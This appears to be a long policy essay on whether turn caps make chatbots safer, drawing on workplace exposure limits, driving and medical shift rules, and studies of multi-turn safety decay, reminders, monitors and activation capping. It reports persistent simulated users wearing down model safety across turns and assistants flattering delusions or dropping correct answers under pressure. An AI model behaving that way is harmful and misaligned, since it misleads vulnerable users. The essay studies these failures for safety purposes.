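*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting a judge's results for the share of bad replies it catches and the share of good replies it wrongly flags, both estimated from examples whose correct labels are known. Suppose 1 reply in 10,000 is harmful at every turn, and the judge catches 80 percent of them. It wrongly flags 1 good reply in 1,000 at turn 1, but 3 in 1,000 at turn 50 because the conversation looks suspicious by then. The flagged rate nearly triples, from 0.11 to 0.31 percent, although the assistant hasn't changed.

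This may be a problem with Llama Guard 4, the classifier that Salmani and Lewis used. *PsychoPass* (2026) tested it on six-turn adversarial conversations. Of the conversations it should have flagged, it caught 24 percent when it read all six turns and 4 percent when it read only the first two. Part of that gap is legitimate, since the first two turns may not have contained anything harmful yet. But the classifier missed about three quarters of these conversations even when it read them in full, so it is a weak basis for a turn cap.

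The company should therefore check the judge against human labels at several lengths. It could also score each reply with and without the preceding conversation, a comparison Salmani and Lewis mention as an initial check on their own results. Even then, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected rates can become unstable when the set of labeled examples is small. For rare harms, having people read every flagged reply is more practical and removes false alarms. They would also need to read a sample of the unflagged replies to estimate how many harmful ones the judge missed.

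Some tasks avoid the problem because they have exact answers. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which the model tracks a changing situation over 100 turns. Software can check the answer at every turn, and the difficulty stays constant. In a comparison condition, a verified summary of the situation replaces the history, much as if every reply followed a reset with perfect notes. This design is very good for measuring r(t) for reasoning errors, but a company would have to assume that harmful replies follow a similar curve.

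A fitted curve can also put the cap in the wrong place even if it ranks conversations well by risk, because a cap depends on the absolute probability at a given turn. Li and colleagues fitted several statistical models to the time at which assistants abandoned a correct answer. The models ranked conversations by risk about equally well, but by round 8 the average squared error of their predicted probabilities was 0.446 for the basic Cox model, a standard tool in medical research, and 0.027 for one based on the Weibull distribution. Always predicting 50 percent would score 0.25. One model scored exactly zero, which is hard to believe and may reflect how the calculation treated conversations that were still intact at the cutoff.

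### A benchmark calculation for GPT-OSS-20B

Salmani and Lewis's results for a simulated user who keeps pressing a harmful request are enough for a rough calculation. For GPT-OSS-20B on the medical request, unsafe replies rose from 10 percent at the first reply to 54 percent at the sixth. No conversation has zero turns, so the first reply has to stand in for the untreated group. The benchmark dose for 10 percent extra risk is then the length at which the unsafe share reaches

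0.10 + 0.10 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.19.

A straight line between the two measurements rises by 8.8 percentage points per reply, so it reaches 19 percent at

1 + (19 − 10) / 8.8 ≈ 2.0,

or about the second reply. The same calculation for their other five combinations of model and request gives between 1.9 and 2.3.

The next step, taking the lower bound, requires knowing how precise these percentages are. Each conversation tree in the short experiment began with two alternative first replies, so the ten trees contained only 20 first replies. The 10 percent is therefore 2 replies out of 20, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 32 percent. The first-reply rates for all six combinations are the same in the long experiment, which suggests that Salmani and Lewis reused them.

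The 20,480 sixth replies all came from the same ten trees. If replies in the same tree had a correlation of just 0.1, the design effect would be about 206, and the set would carry about as much information as 100 independent replies. The 54 percent would then have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Ten trees are also too few to estimate that margin well, since *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50 groups.

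The benchmark would fall to 1.8 replies if the true figure at the sixth reply were 64 percent, and it would be 1.9 if the true figure at the first reply were 1 percent. A company that started from the lower bound, as regulators normally do, would have to set the cap at one turn.

A one-turn cap would prevent any back-and-forth, and even a two-turn cap would cut short at least half of the ChatGPT conversations in the ShareChat sample. If the acceptable increase were 1 percent, as in many studies of people, the benchmark would be 1.1 replies.

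The straight line gives only a crude estimate of the benchmark. Salmani and Lewis report that safety began to fall around depth 3 or 4, which is about the second reply. If the unsafe share stayed at 10 percent until then and rose evenly afterwards, the benchmark would be 2.8 replies. A line drawn from only the first and 51st replies would have put it at about reply 8, although more than half of the replies were already unsafe by the sixth. A usable estimate would need measurements at the second, third and fourth replies, the range that contains the benchmark.

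But measuring this curve more precisely would not make it apply to ordinary users, and a cap derived from it would limit everyone's conversations to protect against a few persistent users.

### When persistent users are a small share of traffic

To see how much this matters, suppose that persistent users make up a share w of conversations at every length and follow the GPT-OSS-20B curve. For everyone else, assume a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 per reply. The overall risk is

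r(t) = w × (risk for persistent users at turn t) + (1 − w) × 0.0001.

If persistent users make up 1 in 1,000 conversations (w = 0.001), the overall risk is 2 in 10,000 at the first reply and about 8 in 10,000 at the 51st. The extra risk stays far below 10 percent, so the benchmark method gives no cap. Persistent users would have to make up about 16 percent of conversations for the overall extra risk to reach 10 percent by the 51st reply.

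The company could choose a much smaller acceptable increase, such as 1 in 10,000. With straight lines between the measured points, the result depends almost entirely on w:

| Share of persistent users | Reply at which risk has risen by 1 in 10,000 | Largest cap allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 | 1 turn |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.1 | 2 turns |
| 1 in 5,000 | 21 | 21 turns |
| 1 in 10,000 | Not within 51 replies | None needed |

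These shares are invented, but each seems possible for some product. A fivefold difference in the share changes the cap from 2 turns to 21, because the GPT-OSS-20B curve is steep at first and then nearly flat. A small error in estimating who uses the product could therefore move the cap by dozens of turns.

The share of persistent users will also change with length if they stay longer, as romantic users did in the earlier example. Suppose persistent users start 1 in 1,000 conversations and all reach turn 20, while only 1 percent of other users do. The overall unsafe rate at turn 20 is then about 5.4 percent, compared with 0.07 percent if their share had stayed at 1 in 1,000.

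### Prevented harm and lost use

The last step is to compare the unsafe replies a cap prevents with the ordinary conversations it interrupts. If 100,000 conversations would each run for 20 turns without a cap, and 100 of them involve persistent users on the same curve, those 100 would contain about 990 unsafe replies. A cap of 10 turns would reduce this to about 824 if the persistent users all started again, and to 412 if they all gave up. It would also interrupt 99,900 ordinary conversations, which is about 600 for each unsafe reply prevented if the persistent users started again and about 170 if they gave up.

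A cap of two turns would prevent about 700 unsafe replies if everyone started again after each interruption, but it would interrupt each conversation nine times. This raises the number of interruptions of ordinary users to nearly 1,300 per unsafe reply prevented, not counting the shorter conversations it would also cut off. If each interruption wastes a minute, preventing one unsafe reply takes about 21 hours of other people's time. That might be worthwhile to prevent advice that could kill someone, but it is hard to justify for an answer that only failed to recommend a doctor.

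Even that comparison overstates the cap's benefit if a persistent user needs only one unsafe reply, because the user can ask again in a new conversation. If replies are independent, the chance of getting at least one unsafe reply in 20 turns is above 99 percent without a cap, about 96 percent with a two-turn cap, and 88 percent with a one-turn cap. In practice, repeated attempts would probably be correlated, which lowers these figures, but a user who can try 20 times will often succeed against an assistant that fails one time in ten.

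For harms that need a long run of bad replies, the calculation should count the length of runs instead of single replies.

### A randomized trial of caps

All these calculations rely on assumptions about how users will respond to a cap, and a randomized trial could measure that response. No company or research group appears to have published such a trial with safety as the outcome, though several experiments come close. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?*, held GPT-4 chatbots to conversations of 0, 3, 5 or 7 turns and found no drastic difference in quality. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial that randomly assigned people to text or voice and to types of conversation, but not to conversation lengths. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the chatbot's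 effects were hard to separate from seasonal effects such as those of holidays.

The trial by Zhao and colleagues is the closest to a randomized exposure limit, although it restricted all use of AI. It also shows what can go wrong. Two weeks after the experiment, 76 percent of people who gave up AI for two weeks answered the follow-up survey, compared with 66 percent of those who gave it up for a day. This gap can bias the comparison if the people who dropped out differ from those who stayed. The two-week group also reported using AI much less than the one-day group, but usage records shared by some participants showed no significant difference. A trial of caps should therefore use logs to measure usage where possible.

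The trial suggested earlier, with caps of 10, 20 or 40 turns and an uncapped group, should randomize users rather than conversations, because someone stopped in one chat will often continue in the next. The company should also interrupt another group at the same turn as one of the capped groups, but let these users return to the old context. If the capped users do better than the interrupted ones, clearing the context probably helped. If the two groups do equally well, the benefit came from the pause, and the company could get it without deleting anything.

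Most users will never reach the cap, and including them in the analysis makes its effect harder to detect. Suppose 2 in 10,000 users experience a severe harm during the trial, and the cap halves that risk for the one in ten who reach it. The overall rate falls only from 2 to 1.9 in 10,000, and detecting this would take about 31 million users per group. If the company doesn't announce the caps, users in both groups should behave alike until they reach turn 10. The company can then analyze only those who do, and about 235,000 per group would be enough, provided it also counts their later conversations.

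The trial should record at least these outcomes:

- bad replies per turn and per user
- severe harms, with human reviewers who don't know which group a user was in
- whether interrupted users resume the same exchange, paste in old text, switch to another product or stop
- whether they finish their task, and how many turns they spend explaining it again
- loneliness, sleep, distress and contact with other people, including crisis services

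Zhao and colleagues blocked more than 30 AI assistants to enforce their limit. A trial of turn caps should leave competing assistants available, because researchers need to measure whether users switch to them, using surveys or browsing data that some users agree to share.

Academics could run a smaller version to study loneliness or lost work, but they could not learn much about rare harms from it. A group of 306 people, the size of Zhao and colleagues' two-week group, could have no severe cases even if the risk were 1 percent.

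A trial would also need a rule for people in crisis. Exempting them from caps would protect them from a badly timed ending, but would leave the effect of caps on them unknown. An independent committee could monitor the results during the trial and stop a group's participation early if its users were doing worse.

Changes in usage limits provide evidence that is easier to obtain but weaker. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped limiting how many text messages free ChatGPT accounts could send (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send*). Later that month, it restored five-hour usage limits on ChatGPT Work and Codex for Plus subscribers but not for Pro subscribers (Gangwar, 2026, *Bad news*). OpenAI restored the limits to manage its computing resources, so the timing was not a response to bad replies. The company could compare Plus and Pro subscribers before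 and after the change to see how people respond when a limit stops them. But a subscriber can presumably return to the same conversation once the limit lifts, so the comparison would not show the effect of a reset.

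## Where the workplace comparison fails

The benchmark calculation for GPT-OSS-20B treated the length of a conversation as the dose and bad replies as its effect. A factory worker who breathes dust is the one who falls ill, but in a chat, text builds up in the model's context, the replies may get worse, and any harm comes to the user. In the workplace comparison, therefore, the user can be the worker, with the conversation as the harmful substance, or the model can be an operator, like a truck driver, whose error rate rises with time on the job.

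| | User as worker | Model as operator |
|---|---|---|
| What builds up | Effects of chatbot use on a person | Text in one conversation |
| What to measure | Time and type of use, across all chats and products | Bad replies by turn or token since the last reset |
| How recovery happens | Hours, days or weeks away from chatbots | An instant reset |
| Matching limit | Per day or per week | Per conversation |

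Someone who sends one message a day in the same chat for two months has had very little exposure, but the model has reached turn 60. Someone who spends a whole evening in 20 short chats has had a lot of exposure, though the model may never have got past turn 5. A cap of 30 turns would stop the first person but not the second, which makes sense only if the aim is to limit the model. The break reminders required in California and China are based on hours of use, so they fit the aim of limiting the user's exposure.

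### Time spent with a chatbot

The four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI is the obvious place to look for a dose-response curve in users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports on 981 people who agreed to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

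People who spent more time per day with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, after adjustment for their starting scores. This may not be a dose-response effect, because participants chose how long to continue after the first five minutes. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and chatted more because of the breakup, and adjusting for starting scores would not account for that. The two preregistered research questions, listed in the companion paper *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), concern voice and personal topics rather than the amount of use.

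The trial also covered too narrow a range of exposure to show where harm begins for people like Allan Brooks. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Brooks's 300 hours in 21 days come to more than 14 hours a day, about 30 times the trial's maximum.

*Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of active users of companion chatbots, found no significant direct relationship between session length and loneliness, but it found an indirect one through problematic use. This suggests that how people use a chatbot matters more than how long each session lasts. People who used the chatbots more also had smaller social networks, but the study couldn't show which came first.

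### Turns as a unit of dose

Fang and colleagues measured minutes instead of messages because people may type several questions at once but ask them one at a time by voice. Two typed turns can therefore hold as much as ten spoken ones. A company could correct for this by counting tokens, but differences in content are harder to correct for. Benzene at 1 ppm is the same substance all day, but a conversation can move from a recipe to a declaration of love from one turn to the next. Haber's rule multiplies concentration by time, and a turn count approximates only the time.

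The trial suggests that giving each type of turn a single weight would not solve this. After adjustment for time spent, people assigned to personal topics were slightly lonelier than those assigned to open-ended topics, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. A limit on personal conversation might therefore reduce loneliness but increase dependence. This comparison is less secure than most randomized comparisons because the assigned topic also affected how long people talked (5.1 minutes a day for personal topics and 6.0 for open-ended ones). Adjusting for something that the assignment changed can reintroduce the bias that randomization removes.

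The usual model of exposure also assumes that the hazard doesn't react to the person. Two workers at the same bench breathe the same air even if one is more sensitive to it, so an agency can set the dose and allow for sensitivity separately. A chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes, and vulnerable people write different things. In the text version of the trial, the chatbot's replies contained about as much self-disclosure as the participants' messages, which Fang and colleagues interpret as a sign of mirroring. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that concerning behavior rose faster when the simulated user showed signs of mania or psychosis.

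Suppose two people each have a 20-turn conversation. One asks skeptical questions and gets one flattering reply. The other is convinced of a grand theory, gets 15 flattering replies, and is three times as sensitive to each. If harm is proportional to the number of flattering replies, the second person suffers 45 times as much harm, although both conversations count the same under the cap. The factor of 10 that agencies commonly use for differences among people would be too small, and dividing the 20 turns by 45 instead would leave less than half a turn.

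Unlike exposure to benzene, conversation can also be beneficial. Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even short-term chatbot use reduced loneliness. A limit on conversation length, like a dose of medicine, can therefore be too low as well as too high.

### Hours at the wheel

Limits on driving hours are a better precedent for the second reading. US rules have allowed truck drivers 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour window, according to the *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Restart Study Report to Congress* (2017) from FMCSA, the federal agency that regulates truck safety. *The Impact of Driving, Non-Driving Work, and Rest Breaks on Driving Performance* (Blanco, Hanowski and colleagues, 2011) lists daily limits of 9 hours in the European Union (10 twice a week), 12 in most of Australia and 13 in most of Canada. Drivers tire in much the same way everywhere, so differences of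 this size probably reflect policy more than biology.

There is decent evidence that long hours of driving raise the risk of a crash. The National Academies' *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Fatigue, Long-Term Health, and Highway Safety* (2016) describes a study in Washington State in which driving for more than 8 hours carried 1.8 times the crash risk of driving for 2 hours or less. In a New Zealand study cited by *The Heavy Vehicle Study*, drivers were 2.6 times as likely to crash if they had driven for 8 hours or more since their last compulsory 10-hour break. A third study found that the odds of a crash rose steadily from the fifth hour to the eleventh, but only for drivers who carried mixed loads from several customers.

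Researchers recorded 98 drivers over 2.3 million miles and found that incidents peaked in the first hour and did not rise with time at the wheel. A limit on driving time would do little to prevent those early incidents, and a turn cap would have the same problem with models that make most of their errors at the start.

Blanco and colleagues then recorded another 97 drivers over about 735,000 miles, counting crashes, near-crashes, other conflicts and unintended lane departures. This time the rate rose with driving time, and by the eleventh hour it was about 60 percent higher than in the first (converted from their log-scale estimate). Regulators mainly wanted to know whether the eleventh hour was worse than the tenth, and the study found no significant difference. But its estimate was a 27 percent increase, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 19 percent decrease to a 99 percent increase.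 The data were consistent both with an extra hour that added no risk and with one that nearly doubled it. A company trying to justify a cap of 30 turns rather than 29 would have the same problem, and the events it counted would be much rarer.

When drivers drove mattered as well as how long they drove. Blanco and colleagues found more incidents when drivers had started the day with paperwork or loading and so drove late in their 14-hour shift. In another study that the National Academies reviewed, time of day had the strongest influence on fatigue, and the number of daytime hours driven was not a strong predictor. The review's panel doubted that anyone could usefully attach a crash risk to each additional hour, because the calculation would have to hold the other causes of crashes at levels that rarely occur together. Hours are therefore a rough guide to risk even for drivers, whose fatigue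 has a known biology, and the number of turns is unlikely to be a better guide to drift in chatbots.

Breaks appear to help drivers, since the incident rate was 29 percent lower in the hour after a break of at least 30 minutes than in the hour before it. The rate fell about as much after breaks spent on other work as after on-duty rest, so the benefit may come partly from interrupting the task. However, drivers decided when to stop. If some pulled over because of a near miss, the hour before the break would look unusually dangerous and the comparison would exaggerate the benefit.

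### Doctors' shifts and handovers

Limits on doctors' hours are a closer match for a turn cap, because ending a shift means handing the patient to someone who knows less about the case. Two American trials tested such limits by randomizing whole training programs. Both capped work at 80 hours a week in every program, so they tested additional shift restrictions, not the effect of unlimited work.

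The FIRST trial, summarized in AHRQ PSNet's *National cluster-randomized trial of duty-hour flexibility in surgical training* (2017), assigned 118 general surgery programs to the standard rules or to flexible ones that waived limits on shift length and time off between shifts. Death or serious complications followed 9.1 percent of operations in the flexible group and 9.0 percent in the standard group. But 46 percent of residents (doctors in specialist training) under the standard rules reported handing over patients with active problems, compared with 32 percent under the flexible rules, and 13 percent reported leaving in the middle of an operation, compared with 7 percent.

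The iCOMPARE trial also compared shift rules, in 63 internal medicine programs. NHLBI's *Individualized Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety and Resident Education (iCOMPARE)* explains that one group kept a 16-hour limit on shifts for first-year doctors, while program directors in the other could exceed it. AHRQ PSNet's *Patient safety outcomes under flexible and standard resident duty-hour rules* (2019) reports no significant difference in deaths within 30 days or in a set of patient safety indicators. The trial did not rule out a slight increase in readmissions and long hospital stays under flexible hours. In a substudy of 398 first-year doctors, those with flexible hours slept about ten minutes less per day, which may be why the limit made little difference to patients.

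Supporters of shorter shifts can cite *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies. It found that shorter shifts were associated with about 11 percent lower odds of death within 30 days, and limits of 16 hours or less with 16 percent lower odds. But most of the studies were observational, and hospitals may have improved in other ways over the same years. Without the studies that ran for more than five years, the benefit disappeared in non-surgical specialties. In the two randomized trials, the risk of death was 1.02 times as high with shorter shifts (95 percent confidence interval 1.00 to 1.05).

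Exhaustion does impair performance. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* describes a meta-analysis of 60 studies in which test performance fell by 1.5 standard deviations after less than 30 hours awake. A plausible explanation for the trial results is that the gain from less fatigue and the loss from more handovers roughly cancel out. According to *Effect of handoff skills training for students during the medicine clerkship*, shorter hours for doctors led to significantly more handovers, and researchers have linked such breaks in care to complications, delayed tests and preventable harm. The trials can't separate the two effects, but they show that a limit can address a real cause of error without improving the outcome.

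### What carries over to a model that does not tire

Sleep relieves a driver's fatigue, but a model has no fatigue to relieve. If a user leaves a chat open overnight, the model's next reply comes from the same context, so minimum rest periods and weekly limits have no equivalent for a model. A reset deletes the model's memory of the conversation, whereas a driver still remembers the day after sleeping. Sun, Liu and Weng also found that some models become safer after a run of ordinary tasks, so one length limit can't suit all models in the way that one driving limit roughly suits all drivers.

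Measuring an operator's errors by time since the last break, including any peak at the start, still applies to AI assistants. So does the evidence on handovers. A reset hands the conversation to a copy of the model that may have no notes, which is worse than most hospital handovers. Sometimes a reset helps, just as a second doctor may notice a mistake that the first had stopped questioning. In Laban and colleagues' study, models did much better when they received the whole task in a new conversation, but that handover was complete. Improving what passes to the next conversation may therefore matter more than the exact turn at which the reset happens.

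### Time limits in the hierarchy of controls

Even where long exposure is clearly harmful, safety agencies don't regard limiting the time as the best response. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* ranks five kinds of measure, from most to least effective:

1. Elimination removes the hazard, for instance by changing a process so that it no longer needs a toxic chemical.
2. Substitution replaces the hazard with something safer, such as plant-based ink for solvent-based ink.
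3. Engineering controls keep the hazard away from people, for example with ventilation or barriers.
4. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, job rotation, rest breaks and limits on access.
5. Personal protective equipment includes respirators and hearing protection.

The first three controls rank higher because they require little effort from the people they protect. For chatbots, training a model not to flatter delusions would be elimination, and moving users to a safer model would be substitution. Teaching users to be skeptical is roughly equivalent to giving workers respirators.

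A turn cap is an administrative control because it reduces the duration of exposure. It resembles an engineering control in that software enforces it automatically, but it fails three of CDC's criteria for the most effective engineering controls. It doesn't block the hazard at its source, since the model's behavior stays the same. It doesn't stop users from interfering with it, since they can open a new chat, and it disrupts their work. It does meet another criterion by needing little action from the user, at least until the conversation stops.

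Although administrative controls rank fourth, CDC says they are useful while employers are putting better ones in place. OSHA's *Hazard Prevention and Control* goes further, telling employers to control serious hazards immediately and to use interim measures while they develop lasting ones. This is the best defense of Microsoft's cap in February 2023. The company did not fully understand why its product was alarming its testers, and it could impose a cap within days, while retraining the model would have taken longer. A company that discovered a similar fault could reasonably do the same, even without a dose-response curve.

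OSHA qualifies this advice by saying that employers should set a completion date for each control, check afterwards that it works, and avoid controls that create new hazards. Its example is hearing protection that stops workers from hearing a vehicle's backup alarm. A reset that deletes a user's earlier mention of suicide creates a similar hazard. Bing's cap shows how a stopgap can outlast its purpose, since Parakhin later described it mainly as a way to slow down bots.

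### Limits that followed industry practice

Workplace limits have a disputed history. Many of the chemical limits used worldwide began as Threshold Limit Values (TLVs), which are set by a private professional body, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH). OSHA twice adopted nearly the whole TLV list. ACGIH defined a TLV as a level to which nearly all workers could be exposed day after day without adverse effect.

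Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, checked that definition against the studies ACGIH had cited. For the 1976 list, they found usable data on 158 groups of people exposed to 70 substances. Among those exposed at or below the limit, 17 percent had suffered the kind of effect the limit was supposed to prevent. For irritants, the figure was 53 percent. ACGIH had recommended a ceiling of 50 ppm for butyl alcohol, although all ten volunteers in one study had reported throat irritation at that concentration. For the 1986 list, the overall figure was 14 percent.

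In the 1976 data, a group's exposure relative to the limit explained almost none of the variation in how many people fell ill (r² = 0.005). But the exposure levels reported in the studies explained 26 percent of the variation in the limits themselves, and 61 percent in the 1986 data. Roach and Rappaport concluded that many TLVs reflected what industry had already achieved, and that "threshold" was the wrong name for them. Two years earlier, Castleman and Ziem had reported in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (1988) that unpublished corporate communications were important in setting the limits for 104 substances, and were the only source cited in the documentation for 15 of them.

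ACGIH's defenders disputed this. Ernest Mastromatteo, who chaired the committee responsible for TLVs, described them as health-based recommendations with published documentation, but accepted that they might not protect unusually susceptible workers. Herbert Stokinger, a former chair, said that in more than 40 years there had been no instance of serious health effects at or below a TLV. Roach and Rappaport quoted both and asked why, in that case, the limit for benzene had fallen from 100 ppm to 10 and the one for vinyl chloride from 500 to 5. Galer (1992) credited programs to reduce exposure with a substantial fall in occupational illness and called TLVs a valuable tool. Even a limit that is too lenient can reduce illness if it is stricter than the worst employers' existing practice. ACGIH still uses essentially the same definition in its *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction*.

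Roach and Rappaport's statistics also have weaknesses. For 1986 they searched only for studies with exposures at or below the limit. Chemicals with low limits could therefore appear only with low exposures, which by itself creates some correlation, so the 26 percent from 1976 is the fairer figure. The groups were small, with a median of about ten people, and the percentages include symptoms that some people might have had without the exposure. But the committee had chosen these studies to support its limits, and in 21 of the 28 cases where Roach and Rappaport compared the original text with the committee's reasoning, people had suffered adverse effects at exposures below the limit.

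A turn cap based on typical use repeats much of this mistake. Because most people found their answers on Bing within five turns, Microsoft's first cap was easy to impose, just as a TLV near existing exposure levels was easy for industry to meet, but that did not make five turns safe. Limits that follow industry practice tend to be too lenient, and most TLVs have come down as evidence accumulated, whereas a cap based on typical use could be too strict or too lenient. Microsoft raised Bing's cap sixfold in under four months.

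A company can legitimately choose a cap for convenience, as OSHA considered feasibility in setting its silica rule, if it says so and doesn't present the cap as a safety threshold. Anyone with access to the logs could also repeat Roach and Rappaport's check. They would compare conversations that ended within the cap with those that ran just past it, and see whether a smaller share of the first group contained the kind of reply the cap was meant to prevent.

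## Controls that respond to what is happening in the conversation

Unlike a turn cap, some controls depend on what the user and the assistant have written or on the model's internal activity. Most of them let the conversation continue. Of the studies described here, only Khalid and colleagues' comparison of fixed and triggered resets tested such a control against a cap, so any other comparison has to be indirect.

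### Reminders

A reminder repeats the developer's instructions or the user's goal partway through a conversation, usually in text that the user doesn't see. (California and China require break reminders, but those are addressed to the user.) If drift occurs because instructions lose influence as the context grows, a reminder should help without deleting any of the conversation.

Dongre and colleagues tested reminders by restating the goal at fixed turns. In their rewriting test, the level around which divergence fluctuated fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 1.8 to 0.6 for GPT-4.1, but it rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama-3.1-70B. These estimates are uncertain because an eight-turn conversation has only seven turn-to-turn changes. With reminders, the typical scatter around the fitted line for Llama-3.1-8B was 4.2, more than the 2.8-point improvement. The line's slope was −2.44,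 so a turn one point above the supposed stable level is followed on average by one 1.44 points below it, and then by one 2.1 points above it. These swings keep growing, so 17.6 is not a stable level.

The customer-service test gives somewhat better evidence. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence of three models by 6 to 12 percent and raised their grades from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. But these models were playing the customers, and their grades were still mediocre.

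*Prompting Against Persona Drift*, from September 2026, has far more data. The researchers had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who were telling a friend about their school day. The 1,200 conversations each had 28 messages, 14 per side. The same four models then rated how strongly the student showed ADHD symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 54. The average score started at about 27.

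| Intervention | Reduction in the rate of decline, compared with no intervention | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 |
| Two-sentence reminder of the persona | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
| Full description of the persona, repeated | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
| New instruction about the specific lapse | 87% | 18.9 |

All the interventions slowed the drift without stopping it. The percentages exclude the drop that happened before any intervention could take effect. Over the whole conversation, the instruction about specific lapses reduced the median decline by about two thirds, from 21.0 points to 6.9. A separate model wrote these instructions after comparing the student's recent ratings with the first ones, item by item. The final scores used the same 18 items, so part of the advantage may come from instructing the model on the items used to score it.

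The study also compared a fixed schedule of interventions with a trigger that responded when the score had moved by about 4.3 points. The trigger did no better overall and was hardly selective. It typically set off four or five of the five possible interventions, while the fixed schedule used three. The benefit of a fixed reminder also faded quickly. Scores stayed roughly level between checkpoints with a reminder and fell by about 5 points between checkpoints without one, although the intervals without a reminder include the steep early decline.

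These models were losing an unusual persona. Reminders may work better or worse in ordinary products, where a drifting assistant loses its usual one. *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, a 2026 study by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, measured something closer to the harm that a cap targets. It scored how far an assistant endorsed unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4. Each of nine simulated users had three 12-turn conversations: one with periodic grounding prompts, one with a single safety instruction, and one with neither.

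Periodic grounding lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73), but by only 0.03 points compared with the single instruction. The interval for the second comparison excludes an advantage of more than 0.20. Most of the benefit may therefore come from giving a good instruction once, at least over 12 turns. Liu and colleagues hid the prompts from the two models that judged the conversations, but a simple test could still identify the condition from the assistant's wording 55.6 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent by chance. The judges' scores may therefore partly reflect differences in wording.

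Anthropic has used reminders in its consumer products. *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (Anthropic, 2026), a Spanish-language page that reproduces the model's English instructions, describes a "long_conversation_reminder" that the company adds to the end of a user's message to help Claude remember its instructions. Classifiers trigger some of the company's other reminders. Reminders take little computing power. An Anthropic test feature dated August 2026 lets developers add a reminder that applies to one turn and then takes up no space in the context.

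Reminders can still annoy people. UX Magazine's *The Long Conversation Problem*, an opinion piece, quotes a user whose long conversations with Claude all turned into discussions of how irritating the reminders were. A reminder can also fail because it repeats a rule the model can already state. In Kruthof's experiment, models restated their constraints almost perfectly but made proposals that departed from them.

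### Warning monitors

A monitor estimates the risk in the current conversation and raises an alert when it gets too high. Li and colleagues built one from their statistical model of when assistants abandon a correct answer under pressure. After each round t without a failure, it calculates

risk over the next two rounds = 1 − S(t + 2) / S(t),

where S(t) is the estimated probability of getting through round t without a failure. If S is 80 percent at round 3 and 60 percent at round 5, the risk after round 3 is 25 percent. The monitor raises an alert when this number passes a threshold that the researchers chose on separate conversations.

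The monitor raised an alert before the first wrong answer in 76 percent of the 88 conversations that failed, typically two rounds ahead. It also raised alerts in 19 percent of the 52 conversations that did not fail. A simpler monitor that reacted only to changes in the user's messages did worse, raising early alerts in 62 percent of the failing conversations and false alerts in 32 percent of the others.

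A cap of three rounds would have interrupted all 52 conversations that stayed correct, while the monitor raised alerts in about 10 of them. But the cap would have ended every conversation before any failure in round 4 or later. The monitor gave no warning in about 21 of the 88 conversations that failed.

The monitor looks accurate partly because 63 percent of the conversations failed. If only 1 conversation in 1,000 failed and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 1 alert in 250 would be correct. The same problem affects any monitor for rare harms.

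Li and colleagues tested the monitor only on recorded conversations of up to eight rounds, and nobody acted on its alerts. The underlying model uses summaries of how much the user's messages changed. A live monitor could calculate these only from the messages so far, so if the test used summaries of whole conversations, the results overstate how well the monitor would work live. The experiment shows that the conversation contains useful warning signs, but not that acting on them would prevent harm.

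One simple way to act on an alert is to show it to the user. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude a browser extension that sent each exchange, with some recent history, to another model. That model looked for 14 kinds of problem, including flattery, overconfidence and invented facts. The extension recorded the findings silently in the first week and displayed them below the chatbot's replies in the second.

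The tool flagged about 44 percent of replies in the second week. Of the warnings they rated, users found 67 percent helpful, and 44 of the 45 users said the tool had made them more aware of potential harms. Their behavior changed much less. They challenged, checked or asked for sources after 8.7 percent of flagged replies when the warnings were hidden and 10.8 percent when they were visible, a difference that was not significant across participants.

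Users rated the warnings most relevant to delusional spirals among the less helpful. They found 42 percent of warnings about human-like self-descriptions and 58 percent of those about flattery helpful, compared with 80 percent of those about overconfidence. Some users took the absence of a warning as reassurance, so a missed problem could do more damage than it would have without the tool. The extension also sent private conversations to a second company's model, which a turn cap does not require.

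### Activation capping

For activation capping, Lu and colleagues measure how far the model's activations lie toward the assistant end of their axis and correct them when they fall below a chosen minimum:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the model, v is the direction of the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along that axis, and τ is the minimum position. For example, if v has length one, τ is 10 and the position is 7, the formula adds 3v to h, which raises the position to 10. If the position is already above 10, the formula changes nothing.

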